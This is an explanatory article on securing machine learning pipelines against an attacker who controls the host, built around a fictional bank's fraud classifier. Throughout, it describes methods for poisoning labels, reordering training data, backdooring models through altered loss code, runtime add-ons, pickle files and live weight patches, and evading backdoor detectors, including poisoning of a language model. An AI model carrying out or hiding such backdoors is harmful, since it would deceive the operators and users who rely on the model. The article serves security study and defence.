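# Security of machine learning pipelines on a compromised host

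## The pipeline, the host and what a compromise means

A machine learning pipeline is the chain of programs and computers that turns raw data into a working model and keeps that model in service. Each program runs on a host, which is a machine together with its operating system, drivers and firmware. A host is compromised when an attacker controls it at administrator level or deeper. Such an attacker can send the model misleading inputs, and may also have access to the training data, the labels, the code, the stored model and the programs meant to protect them.

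Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly left this attacker to other fields. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) concentrates on those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and assigns attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. *SoK*, an early survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), likewise treated an intruder's access to the system that stores training data as an ordinary access control problem. This division leaves open how useful a defence built for the model is once the platform is compromised. Proposals differ on whether to start with ordinary security for the machines, checks on the model and its data, or trust anchored outside the host.

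### A fraud classifier and its machines

A fictional bank screens card payments with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, here honest and fraudulent. The bank retrains the classifier every week because fraud changes. Its pipeline has the main parts that Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, based on the platforms of Uber and Google.

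Payment servers record each transaction (amount, merchant, time, device) and copy the records to a data lake, a cluster of storage machines. If a customer later disputes a charge and an investigator agrees, a case-handling server labels the payment as fraud; payments that nobody disputes count as legitimate. A preparation job checks the new records for anomalies, computes features from the records (such as the number of payments on the card in the past hour), and writes the features to a feature store. Both the training job and the live system read from that store, so a wrong value there can affect both.

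Once a week, a training server pulls a year of features and labels, fits a new model and writes out a file of weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. An evaluation server runs the new model on payments that were not in its training data and compares it with the current one. If the new model does better, the evaluation server adds it to a model registry with its version and test results. Scoring servers fetch the approved file, try it on a small share of live payments and then use it on all of them. A monitoring server collects the scores and, as disputes arrive over the following weeks, works out how often the model was right. The same disputes supply the labels for later training runs.

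| Stage | Machine | Needs to read | Needs to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Payment servers | Incoming payments | Raw records |
| Labelling | Case-handling server | Records, disputes | Fraud labels |
| Storage | Data lake, feature store | Raw records | Features |
| Training | Training server | Features, labels | Model file |
| Evaluation | Evaluation server, registry | Model file, test payments | Test results, approval |
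| Deployment | Scoring servers | Approved model, live features | Fraud scores |
| Monitoring | Monitoring server | Scores, later disputes | Accuracy records, alarms |

The last two columns matter for security. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that a training job has to write model weights but only has to read the dataset, and a deployed system only has to read the model. The bank can therefore deny the training job permission to change stored records, so that a flaw in the training program can't damage them. But the storage machine's operating system enforces that permission, so an attacker who controls the machine can ignore it.

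### The layers of a host

Every program in the table runs on layers of other software. King, Chen and colleagues (2006) stated in *SubVirt* that whoever occupies the lower layer controls the system, because lower layers implement what upper layers depend on. The scoring program, for instance, reads the model file through the operating system and cannot independently check whether the bytes it receives match those on the disk.

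The top layer is the application, such as the training script or the scoring service, with the libraries it loads. The application can normally change only what its user account may change. The administrator account can replace almost any program or file on the machine. Early rootkits, tools that hide an intrusion, replaced the program that lists running processes with a copy that left some of them out. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below the accounts and hands out memory, files and network connections. An attacker in the kernel can falsify the answer to any request for these, including a request from a security tool. According to King and colleagues, when attacker and defender both run in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage, and the one that better anticipates the other wins.

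A hypervisor, which runs at a still lower level, divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and presents simulated hardware to the operating system inside each. King and colleagues built two prototype rootkits that installed a hypervisor beneath existing Windows XP and Linux systems. After a restart, the old system ran much as before, but inside a virtual machine, and the attacker's programs and data were invisible to security software running there. The prototypes are two decades old, but systems are still layered this way, and rented cloud machines commonly run on a hypervisor by design.

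Firmware is the built-in code that starts the machine. It runs before the hypervisor or kernel, so altered firmware can tamper with either one as it loads. Most servers also carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. In a notice issued with guidance on protecting these controllers, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that they run independently of the operating system and keep working when the server is shut down, and that attackers can use them to disable start-up protections and manipulate data on attached storage.

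Attackers do exploit management controllers. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert adding a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active exploitation (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium, the security firm that had disclosed the flaw three months earlier, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. The alert names no victims, so it is evidence about servers in general, not machine learning servers in particular.

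An attacker who controls the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's disk blocks and memory, but has to reconstruct its files and variables from them. At that level, a fraud label is a few bits in a block. With the administrator's password, the same attacker can open the label table by name. An administrator account is already enough to change most of what the pipeline stores on that machine, so controlling the hypervisor helps the attacker stay hidden and keep access more than it adds power over the data.

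The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work as intended for a security guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy. Suppose the bank wants to guarantee that the model now scoring payments came from correct labels and unaltered code. Without some independent check, the trusted computing base for that guarantee includes the kernel, firmware and administrators of the case-handling server, the data lake, the feature store, the training server, the registry and every scoring server. Hardware isolation is meant to remove the host's operating system from this list. Running a checking program on one of these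 hosts adds the program to the trusted computing base without removing any other component.

### Attacks on models, and two defences

Most work on model security assumes an attacker with a few specific capabilities. NIST lists six: control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment and the source code, plus the ability to query the model. The best-known attacks need only one or two of these, but an attacker who controls every host in the bank's pipeline has all six.

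An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make an unaltered model err. In the notation of Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, the attacker turns an input $x$, whose correct label is $y$, into a new input $A(x)$ such that the model $f$ gets it wrong:

$$\|A(x)-x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(A(x)) \ne y.$$

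The first condition limits the size of the change. The subscript $p$ sets how that size is measured, with $p=2$ giving the straight-line distance and $p=\infty$ the largest change to any single feature. The attacker's budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size allowed. For photographs, a small budget keeps the altered picture looking the same to a person. A size limit suits card payments less well, because a thief may vary the amount or the hour but the payment still has to move money to someone. In both cases the attacker does not change $f$.

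Data poisoning changes the training data or labels to change what the model learns. For example, an attacker who labels a few thousand fraudulent payments as honest may teach a bank's next classifier to accept similar payments. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that change the model's parameters directly. Either attack can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives the example of a model that reads ordinary road signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit of 100. Accuracy tests miss this backdoor because the test images don't contain the sticky note.

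Researchers who study poisoning usually limit the share of the data that the attacker controls because, as Papernot and colleagues observe, an attacker without limits can make a learner learn anything. They also restate a theoretical result by Kearns and colleagues that the tampered share of the training data must not exceed $e/(1+e)$ to hold a model's error to a rate $e$. For 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9%. A fraudster who only makes payments may never get near that share, but someone with write access to the whole label table is limited mainly by the risk that somebody notices.

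Adversarial training hardens a model by training it on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each training input $x$, the inner step searches the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes for the $\delta$ that maximises the model's loss $L$, its measure of error. It repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss. In 2017 the method gave 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks tried on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images. NIST still counted it among the most promising defences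 in 2025, while noting that it lowers accuracy. The method assumes that the attacker can only add a bounded $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$ to an input, and that the data, labels, training code and finished weights are what the defender believes they are.

Randomised smoothing offers a proof where adversarial training offers test results. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrap an ordinary classifier $f$ in a new one, which adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ picks most often. If the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, no change to the input of Euclidean length less than

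$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is about 1.16; at $p_A=0.6$ it falls to about 0.13. The probabilities come from sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the original settings as 100,000 noisy copies per input, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. More noise can widen the radius but costs accuracy: on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the 2019 classifiers fell from 67% to 44% on unaltered images as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1. The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works inside, which is its great strength. It does assume that the attacker changes only the input, by less than $R$, and that an honest machine draws the noise, runs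 $f$ and counts the votes.

### How compromises differ

How a host compromise affects the bank depends largely on whether the attacker can read or write. Read access exposes customers' data and lets the attacker copy the model, study it and prepare adversarial examples, but the bank's classifier keeps working as trained. Write access lets the attacker change the classifier itself. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide read and write access into eight narrower capabilities. One of these, adding data to a collection without being able to read it, requires no break-in. Any cardholder whose payments end up in the data lake can do it, including fraudsters. An administrator on the storage machine can normally both read and write.

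The effect of a compromise also depends on how many machines the pipeline uses. Bitton and colleagues contrast production systems, which run on clusters, with research pipelines, where a data scientist does everything on a single host and one intrusion compromises every stage. In the bank's cluster, an attacker who holds only the training server cannot rewrite the original labels, and comparing the labels used in training with another machine's records could expose any change. But this separation offers limited protection, because a tampered file on one host influences every later stage that uses it. One stolen password for an administrator account or scheduling system that works across all the machines also gives an attacker control of the whole pipeline.

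An attacker's control can also be brief or lasting, and how long it lasts is a poor guide to how long its effects last. Altered weights on a scoring server may survive only until the next weekly model replaces them. But the bank trains each model on a year of payments, so labels that an attacker changes in one afternoon can go into 52 successive models. Changes that a training job makes to its temporary copies of the data disappear when the job ends, unless the model has already learned from them.

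Finally, the bank may or may not know about the compromise. During the dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery, the bank trains on, deploys and relies on whatever the intruder has left behind. Discovery lets the bank stop and rebuild, but what counts as finding the intruder is clearer than what counts as finding the changes. The bank may learn that someone controlled the case-handling server for a month and still not know whether any label is false. The accuracy figures on its monitoring server may be of little help, because the bank computes them from the same disputes that supply the labels.

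## What an attacker who controls the host can change

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide an AI system into eight kinds of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of a training step), the criteria for validating a model, and the results of that validation. An attacker with write access to every host can change all eight. Changing one asset also affects the assets that depend on it, though the attacker usually has less control over those effects. For example, even an attacker who can rewrite the training data at will can only influence the resulting model, because the training algorithm determines what the model learns from the data. The attacker can avoid that uncertainty by rewriting the weights instead.

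### Data and labels

An attacker can change labels either in the bank's data lake or in the working copy that the training server makes each week.

If an attacker changes a label in the data lake, the false label carries over into later training runs. It also remains in the table as evidence, because it conflicts with the case-handling server's record of the dispute and with any backup from before the intrusion.

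If an attacker changes the working copy after the data arrive and before training begins, the change affects only that run. The data lake stays clean, so an investigator could check every stored label against the original dispute and find nothing wrong, even though the model learned from different labels. The attacker has to be on the host every week to repeat the change, because otherwise the next model will train on the true labels. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an even briefer change. A malicious add-on to the training software includes a small classifier that picks out members of a chosen group, such as pictures of green cars, as they pass through memory. The add-on changes their labels to "bird" just before the model learns from them. The stored dataset and the training script stay the same.

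Label flipping, the simplest kind of data poisoning, replaces correct labels with wrong ones. Suppose the bank's training data include 200 payments of one unusual kind, such as large gift card purchases made at night from a new device, and 120 of them were fraudulent. A classifier trained on these data gives the next such payment a fraud probability of 120/200, or 60%. The bank blocks anything above 50%, so it blocks the payment. If the attacker relabels 30 of the 120 frauds as honest, the probability falls to 90/200, or 45%, and the bank lets every payment of this kind through. If the year's data contain ten million payments, the attacker has changed only 0.0003% of the labels. The 9% limit from the theory of poisoning applies to a model's overall error, so it does not limit the error on a small group like this one.

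The same trick can also work against the evaluation server. Suppose the test data contain another 200 of these payments in the same proportions, and the attacker flips 30 of their labels too. The old model blocks all 200, which matches 90 of the labels in the altered data. The new model passes all 200, which matches 110. By the true labels, the old model gets 120 right and the new one 80. The evaluation server therefore records 20 more correct decisions for the new model, which actually makes 40 fewer, and approves it.

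The example works because the flipped labels make up a large part of a small group. A few scattered flips usually do nothing. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, mislabelled one to five training examples, trained a model and checked whether it misclassified all of them, repeating this 100 times for each number of examples. A neural network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, never did. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, did so in at most 2% of runs on the digits and 5% on a set of spam and legitimate emails. With three or more mislabelled examples, the attack failed every time because the correctly labelled examples nearby outweighed the false ones. An attacker who wants a reliable result from changing labels has to know which group to target and how many of its labels to change, and can learn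 both with read access to the data lake.

### The order of the data

An attacker can also damage a model without changing any examples or labels. Most training programs use stochastic gradient descent. They draw a small random batch of examples, compute the gradient (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest), move the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeat with the next batch. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who interferes only with how batches are drawn. The paper lists several places where an attacker could do this, including the operating system's handling of file requests, the disk, and the software that manages distributed storage. A host compromise can expose all three.

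The order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous steps left behind. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights at the start of an epoch, $\eta$ the step size and $L_j$ the loss on batch $j$ of $N$. After the epoch, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1).$$

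The order of the batches doesn't affect the first sum, but it does affect the double sum, which pairs each batch with the batches before it. The attacker looks for an order in which the double sum moves the weights away from the direction that the whole dataset would give. Finding the best order directly takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues trained a small stand-in model on the same batches and sorted the examples by how badly it did on them.

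On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, rearranging whole batches cut accuracy from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. When the training program drew new batches in every epoch, the same attack reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Moving individual examples between batches did far more harm. The highest accuracy any of those models reached was 31%, in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only collecting data. In nearly all later epochs, their accuracy was little better than chance. The damage can also last after the attack ends. Manipulating only the tenth epoch left a model about three percentage points less accurate at epoch 100.

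The attacker can plant a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled images. Gradient descent uses only the combined gradient of a batch, and many different batches have similar gradients. Shumailov and colleagues searched for natural images whose combined gradient resembled that of images carrying a trigger, then trained the model on the natural images. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 91% of triggered test images, compared with 99.7% for ordinary poisoning and 11% for a clean model. Success varied widely with the chosen answer. A trigger of white lines that altered the image by the same amount succeeded only 34% of the time. With the flag-like trigger, an attacker who could not see the model succeeded 49% to 68% of the time.

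A defender who checks the dataset will find every file intact. The crude versions of the attack produce a model that fails to learn, which would stop the bank from deploying it, but the backdoor version barely changed ordinary accuracy. To catch it, the bank would need a record of which examples went into each batch and a way to show that the selection was random. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where their randomness came from. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) covers randomness in machine learning more broadly, including both weak random number generators already present in open-source frameworks and libraries that an attacker has deliberately compromised.

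Later results suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on how much of the training order the attacker controls. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and placed them first, aiming to make parts of the network always output zero. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for normal training. They ran each setting once, so a difference that small could be partly chance. Adding 200 synthetic images lowered accuracy further, to between 86% and 88% for most of the models, even though the training program shuffled the data.

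An attacker who controls the order of the training data can also make ordinary poisoning more effective. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that, during fine-tuning of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the training. They worked about as well at the end if there were enough of them, around 100, but mostly failed at the beginning. An attacker on the training server can make sure that the poisoned examples don't all come first, whereas an outsider who slips them into a public dataset can't control where they appear.

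### Training code

A change to the training code can have the effect of poisoned data while every stored record stays correct. In ordinary training, the program applies the model to a batch, compares the answers with the labels to compute the loss, and hands the loss to an optimiser, which adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the calculation of the loss. Their code copies some of the batch, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and measures how far the model is from producing those labels. It then returns a combined loss:

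$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}.$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the ordinary loss and $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the backdoor task. The optional $\ell_{ev}$ penalises the signs a particular backdoor detector looks for. The unaltered optimiser reduces the total, so the model learns both the bank's task and the attacker's.

If the coefficient $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task and somebody may notice. The attack is "blind" because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, so the attacker can't tune the coefficients by trial and error. Instead, the code computes them during training by searching for nonnegative coefficients that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible, a standard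 technique for training one model on conflicting tasks.

| Main task | Trigger and effect | Main accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned | One pixel: "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene: "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
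| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns: add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel: identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Rating film reviews | A director's name: positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The backdoors in the last two rows do more than force a wrong answer on a doctored picture. In the face-counting experiment, the trigger switched the model to a different and more intrusive task. In the film review experiment, any review that mentioned the director set off the backdoor, so nobody had to tamper with an input. A similar backdoor in the bank's classifier might respond to a merchant's name that already appears in ordinary payments.

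Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested the attack against three defences, using the evasion term where it helped. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give every image the same label, SentiNet looks for the part of an image that drives a suspicious classification, and gradient shaping limits how much any one example can affect the weights. The altered code got past all three. Main accuracy fell by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0 points respectively, and the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. A filter for poisoned data would have found nothing, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory while the model trains.

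The best evidence of the attack is its code, which a careful reviewer could find. In 2020, the automatic tests in three of the most popular code collections for training models checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Reviewers read the copy in the repository, but an attacker who controls the host can run a different one on the training server and restore the original afterwards. The attack needs extra computation, so training takes longer and uses more memory, but the bank would notice only if it knew how long the same job should take on the same machine. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the full sequence of computations in each training step with a signed reference. This assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss code, but an administrator on the training server can also alter the comparison.

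### The runtime

The runtime sits beneath the training script and carries out the model's computations on the processor or graphics card. Few engineers inspect it. No runtime has built-in support for every kind of chip, so the major ones accept add-ons from other companies. For speed, these add-ons work directly on the memory that holds the model's data. Rahaman and colleagues built *(A)iSpy* as an add-on of this kind. It runs with an ordinary user's permissions, so it doesn't require control of the host. An attacker with administrator access could install it or replace the entire runtime.

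What the add-on can observe depends on the runtime. It can observe the most in the training version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used open-source runtime, where it can read the inputs, labels, gradients and weights, and change the gradients and weights just before the optimiser uses them. In PyTorch it reaches similar data only through specific access points, and in Nvidia's TensorRT it receives only the inputs to a single operation. Unlike a poisoned file, the add-on inspects the data at each step and acts or not depending on what it finds.

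The main demonstration strengthens a weak poisoning attack. An accomplice outside the bank contributes a single training image with a visible or subtle trigger, the wrong label and a faint noise pattern agreed in advance. The add-on recognises the noise pattern and removes it so that the model learns the trigger instead. It then feeds the image to the model repeatedly in later batches, which multiplies its effect on the weights. Rahaman and colleagues tried this with two existing backdoor methods. BadNet uses an obvious white patch, and WaNet slightly warps the whole picture. The table gives the share of triggered images that received the attacker's chosen answer when only one training image was poisoned.

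| Dataset | BadNet alone | BadNet with *(A)iSpy* | WaNet alone | WaNet with *(A)iSpy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Success therefore exceeded 97% only on CIFAR-10, although Rahaman and colleagues state that figure for all three datasets in their introduction. The effect is still very large. They got nearly the same results for BadNet when they ran the attack inside ONNX Runtime, which shows that it works in a production runtime. However, that test started from the same trained models and random seeds, so it is not an independent repetition.

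Their account of why one image is enough contains an arithmetic problem. They define the effective share of poisoned data as

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_0 \times k \times s,$$

where $p_0$ is the true share, $k$ the number of times the add-on replays the image and $s$ the factor by which it scales the gradient. With $k=200$ and $s=5$, the true share grows a thousandfold. Rahaman and colleagues put the share of a single image at 0.02%, which gives the 20% that they consider enough for a reliable backdoor. The multiplication is right, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% of them and the effective share is 2%. A share of 0.02% would be ten images. On the full ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images, the same settings would give less than 0.1%. Their method includes a step that raises $k$ for larger datasets, and 2,000 replays would bring one CIFAR-10 image up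 to 20%, but the experiments as described used 200. Either the add-on replayed the image more often than that, or the backdoor needs much less than 20%. The measured success rates don't depend on this calculation. It does affect what a defender could hope to see, because each replay is extra work for the machine.

Rahaman and colleagues ran a wide range of detectors against the attack, and none of them caught it. They fall into several groups:

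- **Malware scanners.** ClamAV, LOKI, CAPA, Malcat and YARA found nothing that identified the add-on as malicious. ClamAV had 3.6 million signatures and YARA more than 12,000 rules, but none described an attack on a machine learning runtime. As Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge, the test exposes a gap in the rules and says little about how well the scanners find the threats they cover.
- **Filters for poisoned data.** On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE and TED detected at least 96% of BadNet's poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the data. They detected none at 0.5% or with a single image, since both look for a cluster of unusual examples and one image doesn't form a cluster.
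- **Detectors for backdoored models.** STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning failed against the WaNet models. WaNet's inventors had designed it to evade these three, so the result shows only that amplification didn't make the backdoor easier to find.
- **Inspection of the computation.** The exported model had the same number of operations and the same file size as a clean one. A monitor that used summaries of timing and of activity in each layer scored 0.492 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

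Rahaman and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system, or measuring energy use and data traffic with counters that the runtime doesn't control, but they tested neither as a defence. Harmless rounding differences between systems could hide small changes, and normal variation in energy use could hide a little extra computation.

An attacker in the same position can also store information in a model without visibly changing what the model does. In another experiment, the add-on read the settings used to train a language model and encoded them as 14 bits, each spread over 1,024 weights. Rahaman and colleagues recovered every bit in all 57 runs, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024. The attacker would not have to copy the settings out over the network, which might set off an alarm, because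 the bank would publish them itself when it released the model.

### Stored models

Once training ends, the attacker can edit the weights in the model file directly. Liao and colleagues turned to this method after finding label flipping unreliable. They took a trained model and a few inputs that they wanted it to misclassify, and adjusted the weights to minimise

$$-\sum_{i}\log g_{c}(x_i) + \alpha\,\lVert W_{\text{old}}-W_{\text{new}}\rVert^2.$$

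The first term is large when the model $g$ gives a low probability to the attacker's chosen class $c$ for an input $x_i$. The second term grows as the new weights move away from the old ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The procedure continues until the model misclassifies every chosen input, and it relaxes $\alpha$ if it stops making progress.

The harm to the rest of the model depends on the model and the number of chosen inputs. For the spam filter, a linear model, targeting one email lowered accuracy by 0.68 points and targeting five lowered it by nearly 45. The neural network that read digits lost only 0.35 points for one image and 0.39 for two. Liao and colleagues suggest that a complex network has more room to accommodate exceptions. These are small models from 2018, but the comparison with the same researchers' label-flipping test is useful because both attacks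 had the same goal. Flipping a few labels almost always failed, while the weight-editing attack continued until it succeeded. Because this attack has no trigger, the attacker has to know in advance which inputs matter, as a fraudster planning one large payment would.

Some model file formats let an attacker alter a model without storing altered weights. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, stores an object's contents along with instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file runs those instructions. In *Sleepy Pickle*, a technique that the security firm Trail of Bits published in 2024, hidden instructions change the model as it loads. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes three demonstrations. One changed a small part of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it recommended drinking bleach as a cure for flu. The other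 two left the weights unchanged and replaced parts of the code around them. One of these made a model record its users' private data, and the other made a model add malicious links to its summaries. The hidden instructions can also check the date or time zone and act only on certain machines, which makes the attack harder to reproduce in a test.

Comparing the model file with a trusted fingerprint of the original would reveal that somebody had changed it, because the attack's hidden instructions are in the file. In the GPT-2-XL demonstration, they added less than 0.1% to its size. Comparing only the stored weights would not reveal the attack, because the weights change only when the file loads. Trail of Bits' claim that the attack leaves no trace on disk and can't be detected by a static comparison of the model therefore needs some qualification. Trail of Bits advises against relying on scanners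 for pickle files, because a determined attacker can evade them, and recommends formats such as SafeTensors, which hold only data. A safer format would stop an attacker whose only way in is a malicious file, but it makes little difference to one who already controls the scoring server and can change the weights after they load.

### Models in service

A scoring server keeps its model's weights in memory while it runs. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker with administrator access can give a running model a backdoor by overwriting some of those weights, without changing any file on the server. They assume that the attacker already has a copy of the model and can prepare the new values elsewhere.

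Masked retraining is designed to plant a backdoor in a model by changing as few weights as possible. A full set of new weights for the largest model tested would take up 184 megabytes, and sending that much data to the victim might alert an intrusion detection system. The method starts with a copy of the training data in which some examples carry a trigger and the attacker's chosen label. It computes the average gradient for each weight over this data. A large gradient suggests that changing the weight would help considerably in teaching the model the backdoor. The method then retrains only the weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest. The result is a short list of new values, called a patch.

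Costales and colleagues tested four models:

- a classifier that detects malicious PDF files, with about 107,000 weights and other parameters
- a reader of handwritten digits trained on MNIST, with 3.3 million
- an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 45.9 million
- a model that steers a car from camera images, with 2.1 million

The table shows the effect of changing one continuous block of weights in every layer. The first figure in each pair is accuracy on normal inputs, and the second is the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's chosen answer. The second figure doesn't start at zero because the unmodified model already gives that answer for some inputs.

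| Weights changed per layer | PDF files | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5%, 54.1% | 99.2%, 8.9% | 95.0%, 9.9% | 98.1%, 33.2% |
| 10 | 94.3%, 91.1% | 88.2%, 24.3% | 87.8%, 79.7% | 98.6%, 99.7% |
| 100 | 95.7%, 97.3% | 98.2%, 98.6% | 92.9%, 97.0% | 100.0%, 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 96.5%, 97.0% | 99.2%, 100.0% | 93.7%, 98.5% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| 10,000 | 96.4%, 95.2% | 99.2%, 100.0% | 93.9%, 98.4% | 100.0%, 100.0% |

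Changing a hundred weights per layer produced a working backdoor in all four models that Costales and colleagues tested. The results for the steering model look better than they are, because the researchers counted any angle within 30 degrees of the right one as correct. The attack also improved the steering model's performance on normal inputs, apparently because the model's original developers had stopped training it too early.

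A smaller attack on the CIFAR-10 model changed 250 weights in each of only four layers, a total of 1,000 out of 45.9 million, or about 0.002%. The choice of weights clearly affected the results. Blocks picked at random gave 89.0% accuracy on normal images and 82.5% success with the trigger. The blocks with the largest gradients gave 91.0% and 90.8%, and the best individual weights, wherever they were in the layer, gave 92.2% and 92.8%. The attacker also needs little data. With 1,000 weights per layer and only 1% of the training data, the backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered inputs for three of the models and on 89% for the PDF classifier.

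The smallest patches reduce accuracy enough that a defender might notice. Even the best of the 1,000-weight patches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.0% to 92.2%, so the model made over 50% more mistakes. A bank that learns within days which payments were fraudulent could spot such a change, but one that waits weeks for customers to dispute charges may have replaced the model by then. Comparing the weights in memory with the approved file would reveal any patch immediately, unless the attacker has also tampered with the program doing the comparison.

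Costales and colleagues also defeated STRIP, one of the detectors that later failed against *(A)iSpy*. STRIP mixes each incoming image with several others and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is a measure of their uncertainty. Mixing makes a normal image hard to classify, so entropy is high. A trigger often still works after mixing and produces the same prediction each time, so entropy stays low. Costales and colleagues added two terms to the retraining loss that penalised changes in the average and spread of the entropy. Afterwards, triggered and clean images had nearly identical entropy. Hiding the backdoor reduced accuracy on normal images from 99.1% to 97.4% and success with the trigger from almost 100% to 95.2%. This is good evidence that an attacker who knows about STRIP can evade it, but they tested only on MNIST, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy and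 trigger success the attacker would lose on a larger model.

An attacker who only wants to break a model needs far fewer changes. Rahaman and colleagues used gradients collected during training to find 25 important weights and reversed their signs, which cut the accuracy of one ImageNet model from 89.0% to 0.5%. Anyone using the model would notice such damage immediately. They also designed a subtler attack that adds noise to the gradients late in training. It is meant to leave a model one to three points worse than it should be, a loss its developers could easily blame on poor settings.

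### Altering weights or falsifying outputs

An attacker who controls a scoring server can get a fraudulent payment approved without a backdoor in the model, by changing the model's correct score before the payment system receives it. Rahaman and colleagues describe an add-on that detects a trigger in the input and raises the score of the chosen class after the model has finished. The model stays clean, so a scan of its weights will find nothing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a related attack in which hidden logic in the software around a model changes its behaviour while the weights stay intact. Falsifying outputs requires no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy on other inputs.

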